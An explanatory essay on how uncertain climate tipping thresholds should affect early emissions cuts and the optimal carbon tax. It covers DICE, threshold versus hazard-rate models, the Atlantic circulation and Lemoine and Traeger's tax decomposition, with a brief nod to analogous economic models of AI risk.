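# Uncertain Catastrophe Thresholds and the Strength of Early Precaution in Climate and AI Policy

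## Cutting emissions before the danger point is known

A catastrophe threshold is a level of some quantity, such as global temperature, beyond which a large and lasting loss follows. Nobody knows where the thresholds in the climate lie, and some of the suspected ones may not exist. Governments have to decide how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions this decade, probably long before scientists settle the matter. Since the 1990s economists have studied that decision with models that combine an economy with a simple climate. Some of them study how much the possibility of a threshold should add to the cuts that are worth making now. Since 2023 a few economists have built comparable models of AI development, in which the unknown is how capable a system can become before it can do serious harm. This work is much less developed than the climate literature.

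### The DICE model

Economists call a model of this kind an integrated assessment model. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, developed mainly by William Nordhaus of Yale University from around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes a recent version, DICE-2023. In the model, the whole world produces a single good from capital and labour. Production emits carbon dioxide, which builds up and warms the planet, and the warming destroys part of the output. An imaginary planner chooses, for every five-year period, how much output to invest and how much of the world's emissions to cut. The planner aims to maximise the sum of human well-being over time, with later well-being discounted.

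Three short equations carry most of this. Output, net of climate losses and the cost of climate policy, is

$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,A K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

where A is productivity, K capital and L labour. Ω is the share of output that warming destroys and Λ the share that goes on cutting emissions:

$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^{2} \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \theta\,\mu^{2.6}$$

T is warming since preindustrial times in degrees Celsius. The loss is 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7% at 4.5 °C. The abatement rate, μ, is the share of emissions that policy removes in a given year, and θ is the cost of removing all of them, which falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. The exponent of 2.6 comes from the working paper *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023). It makes each further cut more expensive than the one before, so removing half of emissions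 costs only about a sixth as much as removing them all.

The planner can also express this choice as a carbon tax. The optimal tax equals the harm that one more tonne of emissions does along the best path. In DICE-2023 that harm is $50 per tonne of CO2 in 2020 and $125 in 2050, in 2019 dollars. Many older papers give the tax per tonne of carbon instead. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so a tax of $50 per tonne of CO2 is the same as $183 per tonne of carbon.

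Faced with a tax τ, firms cut emissions until the last tonne removed costs as much as the tax. From the cost curve above it follows that

$$\tau = p\,\mu^{1.6}$$

where p is the price at which clean technology could replace fossil fuels altogether. DICE-2023 puts p at $515 per tonne of CO2 in 2050. The carbon price on the best path in that year is $115, slightly below the computed harm of $125, and the formula then gives an abatement rate of 39%, which is what the full model reports. The rate climbs to 84% by 2100, when warming stands at 2.6 °C, against 3.6 °C under current policies. (The starting rate, 5% in 2020, is simply the effect of existing policy. The planner takes over in 2025.)

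The discount rate affects these figures more than almost anything else. The harm from a tonne emitted in 2020 is $32 at a constant rate of 5% a year and $485 at 1%.

### Why the best path starts slowly

For decades, DICE and related models have produced paths that begin with modest emissions cuts and tighten later. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, called this the climate-policy ramp. The reasoning is that money not spent on early abatement can be invested in machinery, education or research on low-carbon technology, and the richer society of later decades can then cut emissions faster with less sacrifice. Clean technology also gets cheaper in the meantime. In addition, most of the harm from a tonne emitted today lies decades ahead, so discounting reduces its weight. The discount rate in DICE-2023 starts at 4.5% a year and then declines. At a constant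 4.5%, a dollar of harm fifty years from now counts as about 11 cents today.

The ramp also depends on the shape of the damage equation. Damage in DICE depends on the current temperature. It grows smoothly with warming and would shrink if the planet cooled. About 30% of a 100-billion-tonne pulse of carbon is still in the air a century later, but the model has no point at which a loss becomes permanent. A planner who discovers in 2050 that warming is worse than expected can tighten policy then, though the delay will have caused somewhat more damage than necessary. Nordhaus said explicitly that the timing of cuts depends on how irreversible climate change and its damages are.

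Some economists reject the slow-start baseline even without any catastrophe. Dietz and Venmans (2018) argue in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy* that most economic models greatly overstate the delay between emissions and warming, and that correcting it makes significant near-term cuts optimal. In *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer et al. (2024) derive stringent early cuts from the risk of high long-run damages. Steep early cuts in a model are therefore not, on their own, evidence that a threshold caused them.

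### Acting, learning and acting again

Climate policy is a sequential decision. Governments can choose a policy for the next decade or so, learn something, and then choose again, so they don't have to settle the policy of 2080 today. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) uses the phrase "act then learn, then act again", which it traces to work by Manne and Richels in 1992. *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* presented an early model of this kind, with two periods. In the first, from 1992 to 2002, the options were energy conservation alone or conservation plus a switch of fuels. In the second, which was long, policy steered towards a temperature target at the lowest cost.

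In the general form that Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, set out, the planner at time t solves

$$V_t(T_t, I_t) = \max_{e_t}\left\{u_t(e_t, T_t) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[V_{t+1}(T_{t+1}, I_{t+1})\right]\right\}$$

Here e is emissions, u is well-being in the current period, β is the discount factor, and I is everything the planner knows so far. V is the value of starting from a given position and making the best choices from then on. Today's emissions affect both current well-being and the temperature that a later planner, who will know more, will face.

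Most integrated assessment models assume that the planner already knows the future, as Cai (2020) points out in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*. Lemoine and Rudik show that running such a model many times with different assumptions and averaging the resulting policies does not solve this problem, because the planner still knows the truth in each run. In an invented example, catastrophe begins at either 2 °C or 4 °C, with equal chances. A planner who knew the threshold was 2 °C would stop warming just short of it, while one who knew it was 4 °C would let warming reach the 2.6 °C that ordinary damages justify. Averaging the two policies gives about 2.3 °C, which triggers the catastrophe if the threshold is 2 °C and wastes money on unnecessary emissions cuts if it is 4 °C.

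Webster (2002) showed that the prospect of learning can make today's best policy either looser or stricter, so it is not by itself a reason to wait. It matters only if what we do today changes the marginal costs or damages of later years. In a smooth model the effect can be tiny. Using a version of DICE, Lemoine and Rudik found that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raised the optimal tax for 2005 from $7.80 to $7.87 per tonne of CO2, and that it rose to $8.52 when the planner also expected to learn. They note that a model by Kelly and Tan responds much more strongly, and that the reason for the difference is unclear.

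A tipping point, an irreversible change in how a system behaves, undermines this sequence of acting, learning and acting again. The loss remains after the temperature comes back down, and it may occur before anyone knows enough to prevent it, in which case the second round of action comes too late. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007) write in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds* that climate systems can change abruptly "with only subtle warning signs". They recommend treating near-term policy as a hedge and revising long-term targets as information comes in.

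DICE-2023 allows for tipping points by adding a loss of 1% of output at 3 °C of warming. It includes this loss in the same smooth curve as all other damages, so the planner faces damages that rise slightly faster with warming but never jump at a threshold. Barrage and Nordhaus say that the curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damages.

### The Atlantic circulation

The standard example in this literature is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that transfers heat from the tropics to the north (Kalvelage, 2026, *A 'monster web' of ocean currents is set to collapse*). Warm, salty surface water flows towards the North Atlantic, where it cools, grows denser and sinks, which keeps the circulation going. Global warming works against this by heating the surface water and by bringing in more fresh water, which dilutes the salt. Both changes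 make the water less dense. A collapse could cut harvests and fish catches, reduce the amount of carbon the ocean takes up, and severely cool north-western Europe while the rest of the planet kept warming.

Keller, Tan and colleagues (1999), in *Preserving the Ocean Circulation*, added this collapse to DICE. They used results from an ocean model to work out the concentration of greenhouse gases at which the circulation fails, and forbade the planner to exceed it. With a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2) of 3.5 °C, and concentrations rising at roughly the rate of the time, the limit was 776 parts per million of CO2-equivalent. With a sensitivity of 4 °C it was 665. Scientists knew the sensitivity only to within a degree or so, and a difference of half a degree moved the limit by more than 100 parts per million. The limit was also lower when concentrations rose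 more quickly, because heat then builds up at the surface faster than the ocean can carry it down. The ordinary DICE optimum exceeded the limit. Keller and colleagues calculated that, for a planner who knows where the limit is, a collapse costing less than 1% of world output would justify considerably lower emissions in the long run.

After a quarter of a century of oceanography, planners still do not know how much warming would make the Atlantic circulation collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed on whether it can tip at all under realistic warming. They also judged the statistical early-warning signals that some researchers had hoped to rely on unfit for real-world use. Work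 at Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that there may be no fixed breaking temperature, because the speed of warming could decide whether the circulation survives. Treating the danger point as a single unknown temperature is therefore a simplification even for the Atlantic circulation, the case that made the idea popular.

### How to measure the hedge

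The near-term hedge is the additional precaution that is optimal now, before the uncertainty is resolved, when a model includes the catastrophe rather than leaving it out. Economists can calculate it by running the same model with and without the threshold and subtracting the results. Everything else, especially the discount rate, has to stay the same. If they instead compare one economist's threshold model with another's standard DICE, the result will also reflect many other differences between the models.

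The difference can be measured in today's carbon tax, today's abatement rate or peak warming, and the three measures can give different results. Barrage and Nordhaus illustrate this with a limit that the planner knows in advance, a ban on warming above 2 °C, which acts much like a sudden jump in damages at that temperature.

| DICE-2023 | Best path, no limit | Best path under a 2 °C limit | Difference |
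|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2050, per tonne of CO2 | $115 | $200 | +74% |
| Abatement rate in 2050 | 39% | 55% | +41% |
| Warming in 2100 | 2.6 °C | 2 °C at most | about −0.6 °C |

In percentage terms, the same precaution raises the tax almost twice as much as the abatement rate, because each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before. Raising the tax by 50% raises the abatement rate by only about 29%, and doubling the tax raises it by about 54%. Lemoine and Rudik mention a stranger result from the averaging shortcut, in which uncertainty about damages lowered the abatement rate but raised spending on abatement.

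Today's carbon tax and abatement rate are better guides than peak warming for deciding what to do before the uncertainty is resolved, because peak warming depends on the whole path of emissions. In the model in *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the possibility of tipping raises the carbon tax more strongly as time goes on. Peak warming therefore responds substantially, but much of that response comes from cuts that later governments make.

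Too much caution costs little in the DICE model. Holding warming to 2 °C instead of following the unconstrained optimum costs $12 trillion in present value, about 0.2% of the value of all future consumption. This estimate assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, so the real cost would be higher. Still, if a planner risks only a small overpayment, hedging against an irreversible loss seems easy to justify.

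It is hard to decide how much to cut emissions when the location of a climate threshold is unknown. Avoiding a threshold just ahead may be worth a great deal of money, but one far off needs no action yet, and one that the world will cross regardless gives no reason to cut emissions to avoid it. A planner who cannot tell which case applies has to weigh all three. Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, found that significant cuts may be justified even when the planner will learn more later, but also that uncertainty about the threshold can reduce near-term abatement. This leaves open how much, if at all, a threshold in an unknown place should increase early action.

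## A fixed unknown threshold and a hazard that runs with time

Whether a world that stops warming is out of danger depends on how the catastrophe comes about, which economists have modelled in two ways. In an unknown-threshold model, catastrophe strikes when warming passes a fixed but unknown level, so any temperature the world has already reached without harm will stay safe. In a hazard-rate model, catastrophe has some chance of striking in each period, even after the temperature has stopped rising. That chance may depend on the current temperature. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, compare this to a machine that is more likely to break down the higher the pressure it is under. They warn against choosing casually between the two models, because applied studies of climate policy have reached very different conclusions with them.

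### Learning from safe passage

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, built an unknown threshold into DICE. Their planner starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper bound is equally likely to be the threshold. If warming stands at T and rises to T′, the chance of crossing on the way is

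$$h(T,T') = \frac{T'-T}{T_{\max}-T}$$

for any T′ up to the bound. If warming stops or reverses, the chance is zero. Lemoine and Traeger set the bound at 4.27 °C, which puts the expected threshold, as of 2005, at 2.5 °C and implies that warming stood at 0.73 °C in that year. They chose 2.5 °C because it fits the political goal of staying below 2 °C and an earlier assessment of climate risks. Nobody has measured it.

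At the pace of recent decades, the world warms by about 0.02 °C a year. Starting from 0.73 °C, a rise of that size covers 0.02 of the 3.54 degrees in which the threshold could lie, so it carries a 0.56% chance of crossing the threshold. If the world reaches 2 °C without crossing it, only 2.27 degrees remain, and the same rise carries a 0.88% chance.

The increase follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let F(T) be the prior probability that the threshold lies below T. A planner who has got safely to T should then put the chance of crossing before T′ at

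$$\frac{F(T')-F(T)}{1-F(T)}$$

If warming reaches 2 °C without a catastrophe, every threshold below 2 °C is ruled out, and the probability assigned to those thresholds shifts to higher ones. This makes the next step of warming more dangerous than the last one. Reaching 2 °C safely is still good news overall, because the chance that the threshold lies below 3 °C drops from 64% to 44%.

The danger per step rises because the prior is uniform. With an exponential prior, which has no upper bound and makes higher thresholds steadily less likely, each additional 0.02 °C would carry the same chance of crossing the threshold, however much the world had already warmed. Without a tipping point, the best path in Lemoine and Traeger's model peaks at 3.33 °C, so a threshold above that level would make no difference. Their uniform prior puts 27% of the probability above 3.33 °C, which is equivalent to assuming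 a 27% chance that no threshold exists.

If the threshold is fixed, the speed of warming doesn't affect the chance of crossing it. Warming from 0.73 °C to 2 °C has a 36% chance of crossing the threshold whether it takes thirty years or three hundred. Slower warming only postpones the loss, so a planner who discounts the future gives it less weight.

### Danger at a constant temperature

The hazard-rate model works with time spent rather than distance covered. If h(T) is the hazard per year at temperature T, the probability of catastrophe by year t is

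$$1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(T_s)\,ds\right)$$

which is the form that Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, use for any resource under threat. DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks, has a hazard of 0.25% a year at 1 °C of warming. A century at 1 °C then carries a 22% chance of catastrophe. Under a fixed threshold the same century carries none, since the world has already been at 1 °C and survived.

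The planner in this model also learns nothing from a century without catastrophe, because the planner knows the hazard at every temperature from the start. Surviving a century at 1 °C is luck, and the chance of catastrophe in the next century at that temperature is still 22%. As long as the hazard stays above some positive level, catastrophe will happen eventually, and policy can only delay it.

The two models rank policies differently. The table covers the next hundred years in a world that has already safely reached 1 °C. The threshold column uses the uniform prior up to 4.27 °C. The hazard column assumes, for illustration, that the hazard is proportional to warming and equals 0.5% a year at 2 °C.

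| Path over 100 years | Chance of catastrophe, fixed threshold | Chance of catastrophe, hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cool at once to 0.5 °C and stay | 0% | 12% |
| Stay at 1 °C | 0% | 22% |
| Jump to 2 °C for ten years, then return to 1 °C | 31% | 24% |
| Warm steadily to 2 °C | 31% | 31% |
| Jump to 2 °C and stay | 31% | 39% |

Overshooting for a decade adds only two percentage points to the danger in the hazard column. With a fixed threshold it carries the same risk as staying at 2 °C for good, in exchange for ten years of cheaper energy. Cooling below 1 °C nearly halves the hazard but does nothing about a fixed threshold, though it would reduce ordinary climate damage. A government that believes in a fixed threshold should therefore care about the highest temperature the world ever reaches, and one that believes in a hazard should care about every year spent at a high temperature. (Economic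 models of AI draw a similar line between state hazard, the danger per month spent with AI of a given capability, and step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained.)

### Why the best resting point becomes a range

Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel developed much of the theory behind this distinction while working on groundwater, wildlife and pollution. In *Endangered aquifers* (2002), they consider a coastal aquifer. If people pump out more water than flows in, the water level drops, and below some critical level the sea may break in and ruin the aquifer for a long time. They call such an event endogenous if pumping alone determines whether it happens, which means the threshold is fixed but unknown. They call it exogenous if random conditions outside the managers' control also play a part, in which case it has a hazard rate. In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*,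 they give bad weather and disease outbreaks as examples of such conditions for ecosystems.

If the managers knew the aquifer's critical level, they would stop just short of it, whether the loss from crossing it was small or total. When they don't know the level, they may cross it by accident, so the size of the loss affects their policy.

In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) showed that not knowing the threshold also changes where greenhouse gas pollution should settle. Without any risk of catastrophe, the best policy leads to the same pollution level from every starting point. With an endogenous event, which occurs when pollution crosses the unknown threshold, that single level widens into an interval. If pollution starts inside the interval, the best policy holds it at its starting level by emitting only as much as nature removes. If it starts outside, the best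 policy moves it to the nearest end of the interval.

The proof by Liski and Salanié compares the gain from further warming with the expected loss from crossing the threshold. As an invented example, suppose that without a catastrophe the best long-run warming is 2.6 °C, and that at any temperature T the next 0.1 °C is worth 2.6 − T trillion dollars, mostly because it saves on emissions cuts. Suppose also that the catastrophe costs $13.6 trillion and that the prior is still uniform up to 4.27 °C.

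At 1.5 °C, another 0.1 °C of warming brings a gain of $1.1 trillion. It also carries a 3.6% chance of crossing the threshold, which makes the expected loss about $0.5 trillion, so the planner should let warming continue. At 2 °C the gain has fallen to $0.6 trillion and the expected loss has risen to $0.6 trillion, so warming should stop. A world already at 2.3 °C should stay there. Another 0.1 °C would bring a gain of $0.3 trillion against an expected loss of $0.7 trillion, while cooling to 2 °C would cost money without removing any danger, because 2.3 °C has turned out to be safe. Cooling is worthwhile only above 2.6 °C, where ordinary damages justify it. The planner should therefore hold the temperature steady if the world is already anywhere from 2 °C to 2.6 °C. If the catastrophe cost twice as much, the lower end of this range would drop to about 1.6 °C and the upper end would stay at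 2.6 °C.

For the same reason, the best path under a fixed threshold never rises and then falls. A planner who was willing to risk reaching a temperature has no reason to go back below it once that risk has passed.

The interval means that two worlds with the same technology, preferences and prior can rightly settle at different temperatures because they started at different ones. In the example, a world at 1.5 °C should hedge in the near term by aiming for a lower final temperature than it otherwise would, and it has some time to get there. A world at 2.3 °C should stop warming immediately, even though ordinary damages alone would justify another 0.3 °C.

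Exogenous events don't produce an interval, because holding the water level steady is no longer safe. As Tsur and Zemel put it for the aquifer, a water level that did no harm last year may do harm next year if outside conditions are worse. The managers again have a single best level to aim for from any starting point. How far the danger moves that level depends on how much a little more pumping adds to the expected loss. If each event brings a fixed penalty and the hazard is the same at every water level, the best level does not move, however large the penalty, because pumping less would not make the event less likely.

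### When danger favours faster exploitation

A catastrophe can even be a reason to exploit a resource faster. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible collapse that becomes more likely, or at least no less likely, as pollution builds up. They found that such a risk does not always call for less pollution. de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, explain why, using the extreme case in which collapse ends all economic activity. The hazard then has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A planner with discount rate ρ who faces a constant hazard h gives a benefit t years away a weight of

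$$e^{-(\rho+h)t}$$

because there may be nobody left to enjoy it. With a discount rate of 4.5%, a hazard of 1% a year cuts the present value of a dollar of harm fifty years away from 11 cents to about 7. The benefits of polluting come now and most of the harm comes later, so the planner pollutes more. The managers of the aquifer face the same incentive: if they can't change the odds of losing it, they should take more water while they can.

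This result holds only if the collapse destroys nearly everything and the hazard barely responds to pollution. In De Zeeuw and Zemel's main model, the collapse is partial, leaving the economy running but making each unit of pollution more harmful from then on. The planner should then allow less pollution even if the hazard is constant, because some of today's emissions will remain after the event to do this extra harm. If the hazard also rises steeply enough with pollution, the planner should keep pollution lower before the event than would be optimal after it.

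The difference lies in how pollution affects the size of the loss. A more polluted world has less to lose from an event that destroys everything, which perversely rewards pollution, but more to lose from an event that makes pollution more harmful. *Pollution Control in an Uncertain Environment* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) likewise found that the threat of reversible events justifies less pollution under quite general conditions, while the threat of irreversible ones may justify more.

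With total collapse and a hazard that rises with pollution, the outcome can go either way. De Zeeuw and Zemel's equations imply that precaution wins if

$$h'(P)\,W > h(P)\,m$$

Here P is the amount of pollution, h′ is the increase in the hazard from one more unit of it, W is the value of everything at stake, and m is the immediate benefit of emitting one more unit. The left side is the expected loss from making collapse more likely. The right side is the incentive to enjoy the benefits of pollution while they last.

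On rough figures, climate change falls well on the side of precaution. The atmosphere holds about 1,100 billion tonnes more CO2 than it did before industrialisation. If emitting one more tonne is worth $100, then P times m is about $110 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus's estimates imply that all future consumption is worth about $6,000 trillion today. If the hazard were proportional to the extra CO2, the left side of the inequality would be more than fifty times the right. Clarke and Reed's effect could dominate only if pollution accounted for less than about 2% of the hazard. That would be a strange assumption for a climate tipping point, though it could be true of a danger such as an asteroid strike.

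In Tsur and Zemel's models, a fixed unknown threshold never gives the planner a reason to hurry before an unavoidable end, because the planner can remove the danger entirely by moving no closer to the threshold. *Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty* (1998) reports that endogenous events always call for more conservation than there would be without the event.

### Thresholds that look like hazards

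Many real systems don't fit neatly into either model. For example, a natural system may have a fixed breaking point, but a single very hot year could push it over. Lemoine and Traeger's model excludes this possibility by letting only the underlying climate cross the threshold, not random variation from year to year.

Suppose instead that yearly temperatures vary around the underlying average with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that a single year above the threshold can trigger the catastrophe. Over a hundred years at a constant average, the hottest year will typically be about 0.25 °C above that average. A world that stops warming at an average of 2 °C will therefore still reach new temperatures, and under the same uniform prior it faces a risk of up to 11% in its first century there. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because hot years during the warming will already have reached part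 of that range.) Stopping doesn't eliminate the risk, as it would in a pure threshold model, but the risk falls over time. In a second century at the same average, the record will typically rise by only about another 0.02 °C, which adds a risk of about 1%, whereas in the hazard-rate model the second century would be as dangerous as the first.

Whether random weather turns a threshold into a lasting hazard depends on how much of the uncertainty is ignorance and how much is luck. If the planner mainly doesn't know where the breaking point is, a long quiet spell is evidence that it lies further away. But the planner learns little about the future from a quiet spell when the system is well understood and the danger comes from rare bad conditions. Forest fires are closer to this second case, since a dry forest that escaped fire last summer may still burn this summer. Tsur and Zemel's work on fragile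 resources is about disasters of this sort, in which heavy use weakens a system and a random shock then triggers its collapse.

A delay between crossing a threshold and the resulting catastrophe can also make the threshold look like a hazard. In Liski and Salanié's model, the catastrophe arrives some random time after the crossing, so a planner who has stopped warming may already have triggered it. Suppose the world warms quickly from 0.73 °C to 2 °C, which carries a 36% chance of crossing, and then stops. If the catastrophe takes fifty years on average to arrive, the chance that it arrives in the first year is about 0.7%. After a hundred years without a catastrophe, the probability that the world ever crossed the threshold falls to 7%, and the chance that the catastrophe arrives in the next year falls to 0.14%.

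Cooling makes the catastrophe less likely in a hazard-rate model, but in Liski and Salanié's model it can't undo a crossing, although it can reduce the eventual damage. A planner who mistook this for an ordinary hazard would therefore expect too much from cooling. Liski and Salanié suggest reading many hazard-rate models as descriptions of a world where people have already triggered the catastrophe and can only influence when it arrives and how bad it is.

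*Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models cases between a fixed unknown threshold and a hazard that runs with time. Inertia is the delay between an action and its effect on whatever triggers the catastrophe. In the paper's climate example, as described in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), higher temperatures cause environmental stress to build up, and the stress can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised. An ordinary hazard that never falls to zero makes catastrophe certain in the long run, whereas with inertia risk the probability that it ever happens can be anywhere from zero to one, depending on policy.

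In a system like this, the temperature record is a poor guide to safety. Surviving ten years at 2 °C does not show that the world can survive a hundred, because the stress may still be growing. Stopping the temperature rise may not be enough, and the world may have to cool until the stress stops building up. Cutting emissions early also has a benefit that a pure threshold model leaves out, because reaching the same peak temperature later leaves less time for stress to accumulate.

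## How an unknown threshold raises the optimal carbon tax

If the threshold is fixed and the world is still warming, each tonne of CO2 adds to ordinary climate damage and also pushes the world slightly further into untested temperatures. The carbon tax should therefore also cover the risk of crossing the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger calculated how much this risk adds to the tax, using Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE. In most earlier models, policy could change either the probability of a catastrophe or the size of the loss, but not both. In their model it can change both, so the extra tax has two parts.

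### The world before tipping and the world after

The model covers two kinds of tipping point. One strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, for example because permafrost releases methane, raising climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C. The other weakens carbon sinks (the oceans, soils and forests that absorb CO2), reducing the flow of carbon out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75%. Each run contains only one tipping point, and the planner knows its effect but not the temperature that would trigger it.

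Separate equations describe the world before tipping and the world after it. Once the world has tipped, the climate follows its new rules for good, and there is no threshold left to cross. The value of being in that world is

$$V_1(S_t)=\max_{x_t}\left\{u(x_t,S_t)+\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_1(S_{t+1})\right]\right\}$$

The state of the world, S, consists of its capital, the CO2 in the air, the temperature and the date. The planner's choices, x, are how much to consume and how much to spend on cutting emissions, and the planner invests the remaining output. As before, u is well-being this year and β is the discount factor. 𝔼 is an average over random year-to-year variation in temperature, which affects damages.

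Before tipping, the planner has to allow for both possible futures:

$$V_0(S_t)=\max_{x_t}\left\{u(x_t,S_t)+\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-h)\,V_0(S_{t+1})+h\,V_1(S_{t+1})\right]\right\}$$

Here h is the chance of crossing the threshold between this year and the next. Under the uniform prior, it equals the warming over that interval divided by the untested range, Tmax − T. The pre-tipping dynamics continue with probability 1 − h, and the system tips with probability h.

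The equation for V₀ includes V₁, but not the reverse, so a computer can solve for the tipped world first and use the result to solve for the untipped one. The modeller doesn't have to assume a penalty for tipping, because the calculation gives the loss, V₀ − V₁. The loss depends on how much CO2 is in the air when the world tips, and it accounts for how the planner will respond.

That response differs between the two tipping points. In one experiment, the planner knows nothing about the danger until 2075, when the world tips. If feedbacks strengthen, the planner cuts emissions so sharply that CO2 follows a lower path than it would have without tipping. If carbon sinks weaken, CO2 rises much higher and the temperature peaks higher than in the feedback case.

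### The harm from one more tonne

At the optimum, the benefit of emitting one more tonne this year exactly equals the expected harm from next year onwards. To find that condition, differentiate the expression in braces for V₀ with respect to emissions, e. An extra tonne changes both future values, and it also changes the odds between them. Leaving out the average over random temperatures and rearranging gives

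$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial e}=\beta\left[-\frac{\partial V_0}{\partial e}+\frac{\partial h}{\partial e}\,(V_0-V_1)+h\left(\frac{\partial V_0}{\partial e}-\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial e}\right)\right]$$

where V₀ and V₁ are next year's values. Dividing by the well-being that one more dollar of consumption brings turns the right-hand side into the optimal carbon tax.

The term −∂V₀/∂e is the harm the tonne does if the world doesn't tip next year. Without a tipping point, the tax would equal this term.

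The marginal hazard effect is (∂h/∂e)(V₀ − V₁), the increase in the chance of tipping multiplied by the welfare lost if it happens. It is zero if emissions don't affect the chance of tipping or if tipping is harmless. Otherwise, it always raises the tax in the climate runs.

The differential welfare impact is the last term, h(∂V₀/∂e − ∂V₁/∂e). It would exist even if the planner could not affect the chance of tipping. Most of the CO2 emitted this year will still be in the air if the world tips next year, and it may do more harm after tipping than it would have done without it. The term is that additional harm multiplied by the chance of tipping.

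In the climate runs, a year's warming initially has only a 0.56% chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $10 of harm in an untipped world and $20 in a tipped one. The differential welfare impact is then 0.56% of the $10 difference, or about six cents. When Lemoine and Traeger split their optimal tax into its components, this component was too small to show on the graph.

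The marginal hazard effect for the coming year was larger, but most of the increase came from the effect of today's emissions on threshold crossings in later years, which V₀ already includes. (This breakdown is for a planner with strong ambiguity aversion, an extra dislike of risks whose probabilities are poorly known.) Later years matter more because the climate warms slowly. In the model's temperature equation, a tonne of emissions causes only about a tenth of its eventual warming within a year, so most of the danger it adds comes later. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), a follow-up with several tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger likewise explain that the main purpose of the higher tax is to make future tipping less likely.

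The finding of a negligible differential welfare impact therefore applies only to the coming year. Over a century or two, the chance that the world has tipped becomes large, so any additional harm that today's CO2 does in a tipped world matters more. Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, adds up both effects over all future years. In one example, tipping makes each further degree of warming more damaging, and the temperature eventually settles at about 3 °C. At that point the differential welfare impact is roughly twice the marginal hazard effect.

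Several assumptions in Wiskich's example favour that result. The danger persists for as long as the world stays warm, as in a hazard-rate model, and the climate can tip more than once. Nobody notices a tipping event for fifty years, so some of the harm may already be on its way. The example doesn't contradict the climate runs based on DICE, but it shows that the differential welfare impact isn't always small.

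### When tipping makes the next unit cheaper

The differential welfare impact can also be negative, which lowers the optimal tax. Lemoine and Traeger found this in some of their climate simulations. Before tipping, a tonne of CO2 does ordinary damage and may also help trigger the tipping point later, through delayed warming. After tipping, it does more ordinary damage but can no longer help trigger the tipping point. The tonne is less harmful after tipping if this extra damage is smaller than the expected harm from its contribution to triggering the tipping point.

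They also give an example from government debt. The more a heavily indebted country borrows, the more likely investors are to lose confidence and demand much higher interest rates. This marginal hazard effect is a reason to borrow less. But in October 2011 eurozone leaders negotiated a reduction in what Greece had to repay. Other indebted eurozone members might then expect to repay only part of what they borrow if a crisis comes. In that case, the differential welfare impact is a reason to borrow more. With a 10% chance of a crisis and a 50% write-off, for instance, each additional euro of debt costs five cents less in expectation.

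Another of their examples is a ruling elite that enriches itself at the risk of an uprising. If the elite would lose power in an uprising but keep its money, the money might be worth more to it afterward, because wealth can partly replace power. That encourages the elite to take more now, which makes an uprising more likely.

Clarke and Reed's case for more pollution also depends on a negative differential welfare impact. After a total collapse, ∂V₁/∂e is zero, so the term becomes h times ∂V₀/∂e, which is negative because pollution lowers V₀.

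### A rough formula for the extra tax

The size of the effect is easier to see in a simple illustration. Let κ be the warming that one tonne of CO2 eventually causes, and L the loss from tipping in dollars. With a uniform prior, the tonne raises the chance of crossing by κ divided by the untested range, so

$$\text{extra tax}\approx\frac{\kappa\,L}{T_{\max}-T}$$

Climate scientists' central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, so κ is 0.45 trillionths of a degree per tonne. Suppose tipping costs $100 trillion, which is less than 2% of the value of all future consumption. With the 2005 untested range of 3.54 degrees, the extra tax is about $13 per tonne of CO2.

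The chance that a single tonne triggers a catastrophe is about one in eight trillion, but the loss is so large that the expected cost is still significant. The formula also shows why the extra tax rises over time. If the world reaches 2 °C without triggering a catastrophe, only 2.27 degrees remain untested, and the same loss justifies an extra tax of about $20. If the economy has doubled by then and the loss has doubled with it, the extra tax is $40.

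The formula doesn't discount the loss, even though the world might not reach the threshold for a century. If a tonne warms the planet immediately and permanently, it raises every later temperature by the same tiny amount. The first step of warming becomes slightly longer, but later steps stay the same length because their start and end points rise equally. Under a uniform prior, the tonne therefore adds all its risk at the beginning, so the loss needs no discounting.

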